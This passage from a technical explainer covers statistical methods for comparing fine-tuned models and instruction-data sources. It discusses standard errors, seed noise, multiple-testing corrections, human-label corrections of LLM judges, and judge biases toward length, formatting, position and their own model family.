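Published reports seldom include results for individual questions. Wang offers a rule of thumb for estimating the paired standard error without them. With one answer per question, it is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the accuracy of one of the models and $n$ is the number of questions. In the *Olmo 3* add-one test, the base mixture scored 23.2% on HumanEval, so a difference has to exceed about 6.5 points to count. The losses from adding instruction-following data (8.6 points) and safety data (9.2 points) are larger than that, but the 3.6-point gain from code data isn't. On GSM, the threshold for the Tülu 3 mixture is about 2.3 points. The 12.1-point effect of the mathematics data far exceeds it, while the 0.6-point rise after removing the persona data could easily be due to chance. Wang checked the rule only on tests with right and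 wrong answers, so it may not hold for judge-scored ones.

All these intervals treat the two checkpoints as fixed. A significant result shows that one checkpoint is better than the other, but the reason could be the training seed rather than the dataset. Wang also compared models that differed only in their training seed. Significant differences appeared more often than chance in the choice of questions would explain on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, but less often on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. In the MT-Bench example, if variation between seeds gave each model's average a standard deviation of 0.1, the interval would widen from ±0.33 to ±0.43.

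### Benchmarks that separate models better

A developer can also choose tests on which real differences are large compared with the noise. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, define a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst of a group of similar-sized models. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints. They divide both by the average score, then take the ratio:

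$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio} = \frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j - m_k| \,/\, \bar m}{\mathrm{SD}(\text{last checkpoints}) \,/\, \bar m_{\text{last}}}$$

The team used models trained on 25 pretraining corpora. For each pair of corpora, they checked whether small models ranked the two in the same order as 1-billion-parameter models did. The ratio of signal to noise explained 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how often the rankings agreed. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted agreement well.

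The team often raised the ratio by replacing accuracy with bits per byte, a continuous measure that is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. The ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP and from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM, where models with 150 million parameters ranked pairs of corpora correctly 77% of the time, up from 46%. Models this small solve hardly any of the problems, so accuracy has little to measure, but the probability they assign to the right answer can still improve. For instruction data, though, bits per byte could favor a source just because its solutions are worded like the benchmark's reference answers.

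More questions did not always help. A subset of 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects had a higher ratio than the full test and gave slightly more reliable decisions. Ten of the 20 subjects with many known labeling errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

Averaging over checkpoints also reduces noise. When Wang compared two training runs on a test of software repair, averaging the results of five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. Heineman and colleagues found that variation between late checkpoints closely tracked variation between seeds, which would make it possible to estimate seed noise without retraining. However, their evidence comes from pretraining. An SFT run is short and its learning rate usually falls to nearly zero, so its last checkpoints may be almost identical even when another seed would give a quite different model. *Quantifying Variance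 in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) had earlier measured seed variation directly, using ten pretraining runs of a 7-billion-parameter model.

### False alarms and lucky winners

The 5% level limits false alarms in one test, but a developer who tests 15 sources runs 15 tests. If none of the sources has any effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{15} = 0.54$$

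Comparing results on several benchmarks adds to the problem. The *Olmo 3* table for its Instruct model covers eight categories and eight tests, or 64 comparisons. Even if no category had any effect, about three comparisons would be significant at the 5% level on average.

Leave-one-out tests are not independent, because every comparison uses the same run on the full mixture. An unusually good seed for that run makes all 15 sources look useful, and a bad one makes them all look harmful. This dependence puts the chance of at least one false alarm somewhat below 54%, but false alarms tend to occur together. Training the full mixture four times and averaging the results cuts the seed variance of every comparison from $2\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$ to $1.25\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$, and takes only 19 runs instead of 16.

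A developer can also demand stronger evidence from each test. The Šidák correction keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% across 15 independent tests by using a stricter level for each:

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{1/15} = 0.0034$$

A difference must then exceed 2.9 standard errors instead of 1.96. In the MT-Bench example, that raises the threshold from 0.33 to 0.49, so the developer will miss more small but real effects. When tests share data, the Šidák correction is stricter than necessary. Arawjo found that the Romano–Wolf procedure, which accounts for the correlation between tests, performed well with at least 30 questions.

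Choosing the best of several candidates causes a related error. Suppose ten mixtures are equally good, and a developer measures each one's score independently with a standard error of 0.1. The highest of the ten scores will be about 0.15 above the true value on average, because choosing the highest score favors measurements that erred upward. This error grows with the number of mixtures the developer tries.

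Arawjo had a small model sort support tickets using eight different prompts, and treated its results on 120 tickets as the truth. Someone who chose the prompt with the highest score on a random 20 tickets would pick an inferior one 43% of the time. A properly corrected test on the same 20 tickets would almost never identify a best prompt, because 20 tickets are too few to show one. With 80 tickets, the test would rule out the worst prompt 97% of the time.

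Lambert and colleagues released the best run at each model size. This is a sensible way to choose a model, but that run's score overstates what the data mixture normally produces. At 70 billion parameters, the best run scored 72.6, while the three runs averaged 71.5.

The simplest protection is a confirmation run, in which the developer trains the chosen mixture and the original again with new seeds and estimates the gain from the new scores alone. This removes the advantage of lucky seeds and sampled answers, but a mixture that happened to suit the original questions will still look too good unless the new runs are scored on different ones.

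Scores on the benchmarks used to choose a mixture become too optimistic, so Lambert and colleagues kept a separate set that they did not use during development. This works only if developers leave the set alone until the end, because changing the mixture in response to its results makes those scores too optimistic as well. With limited compute, it makes sense to test all the sources once, repeat the few comparisons that would change the mixture, and run the reserved benchmarks only on the final choice.

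### Correcting a judge with human labels

A standard error on a judge's scores shows how precisely a developer has estimated the judge's average score, which can be quite different from the average people would give. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports that, where judge bias was substantial, uncorrected 90% confidence intervals for win rates never contained the true value. Several methods use a small number of human verdicts to correct the judge's scores and widen the intervals appropriately.

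Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula from medical testing. Suppose a judge compares models A and B, and ties are not allowed. Let $\hat p$ be the share of prompts on which the judge picks A. Let $q_A$ be the chance that the judge picks A when people prefer A, and $q_B$ the chance that it picks B when people prefer B. The corrected estimate of how often people prefer A is

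$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_B - 1}{q_A + q_B - 1}$$

In the previous section's example, people prefer A on 55% of prompts, but the judge picks it on only 46.55% because $q_A$ is 0.65 and $q_B$ is 0.76. The formula gives (0.4655 + 0.76 − 1) / 0.41 = 0.55, which matches people's actual preference.

In practice, the developer has to estimate $q_A$ and $q_B$ from human verdicts, and the errors in those estimates matter. If there are $n$ prompts in the test, and people preferred A on $m_A$ of the labeled prompts and B on $m_B$, the variance is approximately

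$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \hat\theta^2\,\dfrac{q_A(1-q_A)}{m_A} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_B(1-q_B)}{m_B}}{(q_A + q_B - 1)^2}$$

With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and 100 labeled examples of each kind, the 95% interval in this example is 55% plus or minus 18 points. Asking people about 200 random prompts and ignoring the judge would give plus or minus 7 points. The correction removes the bias, but the judge is so unreliable that the corrected result is less precise than human verdicts alone.

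The formula of Lee and colleagues implies that a judge equally accurate in both directions must match people's verdicts at least 85% of the time before this method can beat human verdicts alone, even with unlimited test prompts. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, where the comparisons were easier. Two checkpoints that differ by one source are likely to be hard to compare.

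The method assumes that $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the same for the labeled examples and the test. The share of cases in which people prefer A can differ between the two sets, so a developer can reuse old labels when only that share has changed. But a new source can alter the style of a model's answers and thereby change the judge's error rates, so labels for one pair of checkpoints may not be valid for another.

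Prediction-powered inference makes a different assumption. People label a random sample $L$ of $n_L$ of the $N$ test prompts, and the developer uses the judge's average error on that sample to correct its scores on all of them:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n_L}\sum_{i \in L}\left(H_i - \lambda J_i\right)$$

$J_i$ and $H_i$ are the judge's and the person's scores for prompt $i$, or their scores for the difference between two models. The weight $\lambda$ is near 1 for an accurate judge and near 0 for a useless one, when only the human scores count. With enough labels, the result is therefore at least as precise as the human scores alone. A developer comparing two checkpoints on a fixed set of prompts can easily draw a random sample, so this is usually the better of the two methods.

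Arawjo gives a formula for how many human labels the combined data are worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n_L}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - n_L/N\right)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. In the example, $\rho^2$ is about 0.17, so 200 human verdicts plus the judge's verdicts on all 805 prompts are worth about 229 human verdicts. Telling a true 55% from an even split takes about 380 human verdicts. With a judge that agreed with people 85% of the time, the same 200 would be worth about 317. Arawjo recommends a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using.

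The correction is needed even when the judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, uncorrected tests gave the most false alarms when agreement was about 0.8 to 0.9, a level that researchers often call almost perfect. One likely reason is that a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias toward one model becomes statistically significant.

In a constructed example, a judge scored answers from two versions of a system on 60 items, and its bias toward longer answers almost exactly cancelled a true improvement of 1.5 points out of 25. The uncorrected difference was −0.08, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98, even though the judge's agreement with human labels was 0.83. With 15 labeled items per version, the corrected difference was 1.43, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

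For the human labels, a person must score both models' answers to each sampled prompt, and the developer can't choose the prompts that look most interesting. Arawjo treats 15 labels per model as the minimum and advises at least 30. The developer also has to adjust the judge's prompt using other data. If people rewrite the prompt to fix the judge's mistakes on the labeled examples, the judge will be more accurate on those examples than on the rest, and the correction will be too small.

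## When the judge rewards length and style

On AlpacaEval, models that gave longer and more varied answers tended to win. Across the 13-billion-parameter models that Wang and colleagues trained on different datasets, the win rate correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in a model's answers. The team did not believe that GPT-4, the judge, was merely counting tokens, because it performs well on so many other tasks, but they concluded that its preferences reflect more than a model's ability. For example, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on ShareGPT won 70.5% of the time, while a 65-billion-parameter model trained on the Human+GPT mixture won 61.8%. The larger model nevertheless solved more than twice as many GSM problems.

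The correlation alone doesn't prove that the judge is biased. A long answer may contain more useful information, and datasets with long answers also differ from the rest in other ways. Experiments that change an answer's length or style but keep its content the same give better evidence.

### Why this bias matters for choosing data

Fine-tuned models learn to write answers about as long as those in their training data. The figures that Wang and colleagues published for their twelve datasets imply a correlation of about 0.91 between the average answer length in a dataset and the AlpacaEval win rate of the model trained on it. Average answer length alone could therefore have predicted much of the ranking before any of the models were trained.

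Suppose a model trained with source A gives answers of 150 words with a true quality of 7.0, and a model trained with source B gives answers of 300 words with a true quality of 6.8. The judge adds 0.3 points per 100 words. It scores A at 7.0 + 0.45 = 7.45 and B at 6.8 + 0.90 = 7.70, so the developer picks the wrong source. In general, the measured difference is

$$\hat d = (Q_A - Q_B) + \beta\,(L_A - L_B)$$

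where $Q$ is true quality, $L$ is average length in hundreds of words, and $\beta$ is what the judge adds per 100 words. Here $\hat d$ = 0.2 − 0.45 = −0.25. Asking more questions would not correct this.

The same judge could still rank unrelated models fairly well. If one model is three points better than another, a length bonus of half a point won't change their order. Two mixtures that differ by one source are usually much closer in quality, and that source may cause the difference in length. In the example, a gap of 67 words is enough to cancel A's advantage.

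### The order of the answers

Some judges favor the answer in a particular position, often the first. This is easier to fix than length bias because an answer's position doesn't depend on its source. Randomizing the order, as AlpacaEval does, removes the effect on the average win rate. Judging each pair in both orders (the swap test) does too, and also shows how often the order changes the verdict.

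Soumik gave five judges 50 pairs of identical answers and found almost no preference for either position, but identical answers are easy to call a tie. When he ran the swap test on real MT-Bench pairs and counted contradictory verdicts as ties, Claude Sonnet 4 had ties on 32.8% of them. A judge can favor neither position on average and still often change its verdict when the answers are swapped.

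Other judges do clearly prefer the answer placed first. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) took 500 pairs with human labels and moved the better answer from first place to second. The share of correct verdicts that became wrong was 7.9% for DeepSeek R1, 9.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 25.4% for Kimi K2 and 45.8% for Qwen3 8B.

Counting contradictions as ties can lower a judge's measured accuracy when one answer is clearly better. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer is superficially appealing, this practice lowered the accuracy of all five of Soumik's judges by 1.5 to 11.1 points, because a tie counted as a mistake. A developer who only needs a win rate can avoid this by averaging the two verdicts, so that a contradiction counts as half a win for each model.

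### Padding and markdown

To isolate length, Soumik had a model expand 50 answers to about 2.8 times their original length without adding new facts. To isolate formatting, he paired plain prose with the same content in markdown, the notation chat models use for headings, bullet lists and bold type. The table shows how much more often each judge chose the longer or formatted answer than the other one. A score of 1 means the judge always chose the longer or formatted answer, and 0 means it had no preference.

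| Judge | Longer answer | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three of the judges favored padding. Claude slightly favored the shorter answers, but with 50 pairs a score of −0.12 could easily be chance. A developer therefore can't assume that every judge rewards length, or use a figure measured on one judge to correct another's scores.

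All five judges could recognize when extra length was useful. Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, and the judges preferred the full versions 88% to 100% of the time.

The preference for markdown was stronger and more common. People may find formatted answers easier to read, so Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The sample is small, but the gap is large for most of the judges. The experiment tested markdown as a whole, so it doesn't show how much bullet lists contribute on their own.

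A source whose answers are full of headings and bullets will probably teach the model to write that way. If the judge is Gemini 2.5 Pro, training on that source could raise the win rate without improving the content of the model's answers.

### Early evidence that style outweighs facts

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) rewrote one model's answers to the Arena-Hard prompts in several ways and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Compressing the answers as much as possible lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%.

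These numbers reflect several causes. Most users would also dislike a sarcastic assistant, and extreme compression can remove useful explanation. The judge may also have missed the false facts, which would reflect a lack of knowledge rather than a preference for style. Either problem lets a source that teaches fluent mistakes score well.

The team also asked four judges for separate verdicts on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness, plus an overall verdict. Across models, the style score had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. Each judge gave all its verdicts on an answer together, so a good overall impression may have raised the style score, rather than style improving the overall impression.

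For choosing data, the most useful result is a comparison of Llama 3 8B models trained on different instruction datasets. The first three columns are averages of checkable benchmarks, and the last is the Arena-Hard score from a GPT-4 Turbo judge:

| Training data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Tülu mixture | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
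| UltraChat | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| Magpie (synthetic) | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |

The Tülu mixture ranked first on all three groups of checkable tests but last on Arena-Hard, which is scored by a judge model. A developer who looked only at Arena-Hard would have chosen Magpie, which scored seven points lower than Tülu on instruction following and on safety.

The judge may have been right about what people like. Across eight leading models, Feuer and colleagues found that Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, but only at 0.51 with LiveBench, a benchmark with checkable answers. People who vote quickly on a website may also reward style. A chat model needs to do well on both kinds of test because they measure different things.

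### Confident tone, citations and unlisted biases

Zhou and colleagues tested 18 judges, including reward models, for a wider range of biases. They started with pairs of answers that people had ranked. A model then rewrote the worse answer to add one feature, such as a citation or a confident tone, and removed that feature from the better answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked that the better answer was still better. The table gives the percentage of a judge's correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewriting:

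| Judge | Length | Formatting | Confident tone | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 9.0 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 11.6 | 10.6 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 41.2 | 22.4 | 17.7 | 12.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 35.3 | 28.2 |

Length and formatting caused more errors than tone or citations for every judge in the table. A judge's accuracy on ordinary pairs poorly predicts how often these features will mislead it. Before the rewriting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini were both right on about 89% of the length pairs, but the added length misled o4-mini nearly three times as often.

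These percentages partly reflect ordinary inconsistency in the judges' verdicts. Across the study's twelve biases, the changes turned 384 of Claude's correct verdicts into wrong ones and 291 of its wrong verdicts into correct ones, for a net loss of 2.1 points of accuracy. GPT-3.5's net loss was 21.5 points.

The check by Gemini 2.5 Pro may bias the results in the other direction. It removed about 40% of the length and formatting pairs, and Soumik found that this model favors long and formatted answers. Gemini may therefore have misjudged and discarded some valid pairs, which would make the remaining pairs easier than a fair sample.

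The effect of real citations is more complicated. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared researchers' votes with the verdicts of four open-weight judges on 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions, using a regression to separate the effects of citations, length and content. People were 1.8 percentage points more likely to choose an answer when its range of sources was one standard deviation wider, and the judges were 5.2 to 7.5 points more likely. People were 3.5 points less likely to choose an answer when it contained more citations in total. The judges disagreed on this, and Skywork, a judge trained specially for the task, was 12.8 points less likely to choose such an answer.

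People could open the cited papers, but the judges were given only the text. A source that teaches a model to cite many different papers could therefore get higher scores from a judge even if the papers don't support the claims. But the study is observational, and answers with varied citations may be better in ways the regression did not capture.

A developer can't list every bias in advance, so *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searches for new ones automatically. A strong model rewrites the worse answer in each pair to exploit a known bias, and the judge under test explains its wrong verdicts. The strong model then reads the explanations, proposes new biases and tests each on JudgeBench. The search found between 14 and 48 biases per judge, such as a preference for novel information. On average, they raised the error rate by 6.9 points.

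The system keeps any bias that raises the error rate even slightly, so some of the biases on these lists are probably there by chance. The team also built a harder set of pairs, JudgeBench-Pro, on which four of five strong judges did no better than guessing. Those pairs are deliberately misleading, so judges should make fewer errors when comparing ordinary answers from two checkpoints.

### Length-controlled win rates

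The best-known correction for length is length-controlled AlpacaEval, which estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the reference model's. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$q_i = \mathrm{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_i^m - \ell_i^b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_i\right)$$

Here $q_i$ is the predicted probability that the tested model $m$ beats the reference model $b$ on instruction $i$. The first term, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, is the difference in overall strength. In the second term, $\ell_i^m$ and $\ell_i^b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and $\phi_m$ is how strongly length affects the verdict for model $m$. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in length matters less. The last term accounts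 for differences in difficulty between instructions, and $\gamma_i$ is estimated from all the models on the leaderboard.

The length-controlled win rate sets the length term to zero and averages the remaining predictions:

$$\text{LC win rate}(m) = \frac{100}{805}\sum_{i=1}^{805} \mathrm{logistic}\bigl(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_i\bigr)$$

For example, suppose a model is exactly as strong as the reference model, its answers are always one standard deviation longer, and $\phi_m$ is 0.8. The judge would prefer its answers with probability logistic(0.8 × 0.76) = 0.65. Setting the length term to zero lowers the probability to 0.50.

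Dubois and colleagues tested the method by asking models to be more or less wordy. GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible. The length-controlled win rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. Length control raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though this increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

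The regression includes a small penalty on large values of $\phi_m$ because the correction can be manipulated. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving only some of the best intact. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%. The correction raised it to 25.9% without the penalty, because it attributed the losses to length, and to 12.2% with the penalty.

Better data may make answers longer for good reasons. For example, a source of thorough explanations can teach a model to include a warning or a step it would otherwise omit. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides the win rate into two parts: desirability, which covers matters such as correctness and does not depend on length, and the amount of information, which does. By this account, length affects the judge mainly through the information an answer contains. The regression can't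 distinguish useful information from padding, so it removes credit for both. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that comparing answers as if they had equal length is a simplifying assumption.

The correction can also be too weak. If a new source makes every answer longer by a similar amount, the length term is almost the same for every instruction. The regression then has little information to separate length from overall strength, and the penalty on $\phi_m$ favors attributing the effect to strength.

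Reporting the ordinary win rate, the length-controlled win rate and the average answer length together helps show whether length decided the result. If both win rates favor the same source, length is unlikely to have decided it. If they favor different sources, someone should read a sample of the longer answers to see whether the added text is useful.

### Better prompts and panels of judges

When Hou and colleagues told four judge models to ignore length, at least 97% of each judge's verdicts stayed the same, even though two of the four strongly favored longer answers.

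Giving the judge a rubric, a list of criteria to score, also did little to improve its judgments. Soumik's rubric had five criteria, including accuracy and completeness. On MT-Bench, it changed agreement with people by −1.0 to +2.2 points, with no statistically significant changes. On LLMBar, it lowered Llama's accuracy by 8 points.

Asking judges to analyze step by step before giving a verdict worked better. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by about 7 points and reduced its markdown score from 0.68 to 0.49. Gemini 2.5 Pro's markdown score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, which is still a strong preference.

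A judge can agree more with people and still become more biased. Combining a rubric, step-by-step analysis and the swap test gave Claude its highest agreement on MT-Bench, but its markdown score rose to 0.73. No method that Soumik tested consistently reduced length bias across the judges. To reduce formatting bias, he recommends converting both answers to the same format before judging. This works for ordinary prose, but it can spoil tables or code, and it hides any real benefit of clear formatting.

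A panel averages the verdicts of several judges, which reduces random error but removes a bias only if some judges have the opposite bias. An equal average of Soumik's five judges would have a length score of 0.18, much lower than Llama's 0.44, because two judges did not favor padding. The markdown score would still be 0.53 because all five favor markdown. A majority vote could be worse, since four of the five strongly prefer it. A panel also costs more, so it makes sense to measure each judge's biases first and choose judges whose biases differ.

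### Correcting or retraining the judge

Human labels allow a correction that doesn't depend on the judge following instructions. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the judge's confidence after each verdict. If the judge is 80% confident in the first answer whenever that answer is much longer, but people prefer it in only 65% of those cases, the method lowers the confidence to about 65%. It learns many such adjustments at once from labeled pairs, using the judge's confidence and a numerical representation of how the two answers differ.

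On five collections of human preferences, the method reduced the median order-related error by about 64% and the length-related error by about 60%. The alternatives, which included length control and averaging over both orders, reduced these errors by at most 36% and 22%. Accuracy was on average 4.6 points higher than with the uncorrected judge. Giving the method explicit information about which answer was longer reduced the length-related error by about another third.

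The gains depend on having enough labels. The largest collection had about 73,900 pairs. On MT-Bench, with only 709, much larger errors remained and accuracy only matched that of the best alternative. The method also learns to imitate the people who supplied the labels, so it keeps any preference they share for long or formatted answers. For a single comparison between two checkpoints, prediction-powered inference is usually simpler and doesn't require naming the bias in advance.

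Reward models give each answer a numerical score. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* subtracts from it the average score of answers with a similar length, which requires no new labels. Across 33 reward models, this raised performance on RewardBench, a test of such models, by an average of 3.11 points. Like length control, it also removes credit for any real quality that tends to come with length.

Zhou and colleagues instead retrained the judge. They added wrong answers with attractive features to its training data to teach it not to rely on those features. For a judge based on Qwen2.5 7B, the share of correct verdicts that the biases reversed fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without the added examples reduced the share only to 20.7%, but the resulting judge scored 0.7 to 3.7 points higher on four general tests of judging than the one trained with them.

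The retrained judge may have overcorrected. It was right on 72.1% of the original pairs but on 77.4% of those in which the worse answer had the attractive feature. It seems to have learned to treat length, formatting or confidence as a sign of a worse answer, which would penalize a source that teaches thorough, well-organized answers. The benchmark can't detect this because the worse answer always has the feature. A developer should also test the judge on pairs in which the better answer is longer or more heavily formatted.

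## When the judge and the training data come from related models

Many instruction datasets contain answers written by a generator model, and the judge may be that same model or a closely related one. If the judge favors text that resembles its own, it will overrate models fine-tuned on the generator's answers. A ranking of datasets based on the judge's scores will then partly reflect how closely each generator is related to the judge.

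### Judges that favor their own answers

Researchers first studied a simpler case called self-preference, in which a judge overrates answers it wrote. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reported that language models can often recognize their own text and tend to prefer it. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka and Takahashi, 2024) found significant self-preference in GPT-4.

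A judge that prefers its own answers 60% of the time may be biased, or it may write better answers. An ordinary win rate can't distinguish the two, as *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts an independent "gold" judgment of each answer from the judge's score. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares the judge's ranking of its own answer with outside judges' rankings of it. Every judge ranked its own answer more favorably than the outside judges did. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names does little to prevent it.

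The preference extends to other models in the judge's family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight families compare answers from the same four families, with no judge scoring its own text. The Yi judge chose Yi's answers 49.7% of the time, while the other three judges chose them 42.1% of the time, a difference of 7.6 points. The difference was the same for Qwen, whose answers were chosen 62.0% of the time by the Qwen judge and 54.4% of the time by the others. The Qwen judge's raw rate makes it look much more biased than the Yi judge, but it was higher because judges in general preferred Qwen's answers.

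The gain ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families. A comparison of a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others correlated at 0.95 with the families' estimated strength, so it would mostly have measured how good each family was. People also judged some of the same pairs, and their verdicts did not account for the effect.

### Recognition, familiarity or quality

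Judges may prefer their own writing because they recognize it. The 2024 study found that models better at recognizing their own text also preferred it more strongly. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each answer and found that self-preference differed clearly between the answers they recognized and those they didn't. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), identical text received different scores when the label naming its author changed.

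Wataoka and Takahashi proposed familiarity instead. They found that judges gave text with low perplexity higher scores than people did, whether or not the judge had written it. Awuni and colleagues found a similar pattern for model families. The judges' perplexity was about 2 on answers from their own family and 4 on answers from others, and accounting for this difference shrank the measured family effect by 61%. But this is only a correlation, and an answer can be both predictable and good. The label experiment also shows that familiarity can't be the whole explanation, since the wording stayed the same.

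Real quality is harder to rule out as the reason for a judge's preference when the questions are difficult. A judge that can't solve a problem may accept its own wrong answer because it fails to detect the mistake. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge favors its own wrong answer with how often it favors a wrong answer from a model of similar ability, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

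For choosing data, the exact mechanism matters less than whether fine-tuning can pass the judge's preferred features on to another model.

### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested this directly. They distinguish three ways in which a generator and a judge can be related:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, through fine-tuning or through training on its output.
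- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

The main experiment tested the first kind. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts from the public UltraFeedback collection. The team fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B separately on each set of answers, starting from the pretrained versions so that the students had not already learned from another chatbot's answers. The same three models then judged the students in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

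Let $\mathrm{WR}(i,j)$ be the win rate of the student trained on model $i$'s answers when model $j$ is the judge. The preference leakage score is

$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\mathrm{WR}(i,i) - \mathrm{AVG}(i,j)}{\mathrm{AVG}(i,j)} + \frac{\mathrm{WR}(j,j) - \mathrm{AVG}(j,i)}{\mathrm{AVG}(j,i)}\right]$$

where $\mathrm{AVG}(i,j)$ is the average of $\mathrm{WR}(i,i)$ and $\mathrm{WR}(i,j)$. In one AlpacaEval 2 comparison, GPT-4o preferred the GPT-4o student 55.1% of the time, while Gemini preferred it only 36.8% of the time. The average is 45.95%, and GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above it. For the Gemini student, the win rates were 63.2% from Gemini and 44.9% from GPT-4o, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above the average. The score is the mean of the two, 18.4%.

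When there are no ties, the formula simplifies to the gap between the two judges divided by $4a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the average win rate. For evenly matched students, the score is therefore close to the gap in percentage points (18.3 in the example). For very unequal pairs, the score looks worse than the gap. If a student wins only 20% of the time on average, for example, a 10-point gap gives a score of 15.6%.

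The results, in percent, were:

| Generators, also used as judges | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7 | 18.4 | 37.1 | 18.6 |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1 | 19.8 | 25.4 | 18.4 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

Leakage was large in both pairs that included Gemini and almost absent between GPT-4o and Llama. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was added as a judge, average leakage scores were 10 to 15% for its pairs with GPT-4o and Gemini, but between −3.5 and 0.9% for its pair with Llama.

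A score near zero means that the two judges gave the students similar win rates. This would also happen if both judges overrated the same student by the same amount, so it does not prove that either judge is fair. A high score does not show which judge is responsible. Human comparisons of answers to 100 of the AlpacaEval questions suggested that Gemini was the most biased toward its own student and Llama the least.

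### How close the relationship has to be

Further tests used the Mistral students, with GPT-4o and Gemini as the original generators. The scores are averages over the two benchmarks:

| Relationship between generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, new student given the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, new student given different prompts | 22.3% |
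| Same family and series (for example, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (for example, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

The inheritance results matter most for public datasets. In those tests, a Mistral model trained on the judge's answers generated the training data for a second Mistral model, and the judge favored the second model almost as strongly as the first. A dataset can therefore be closely related to GPT-4o even if its documentation lists a different generator.

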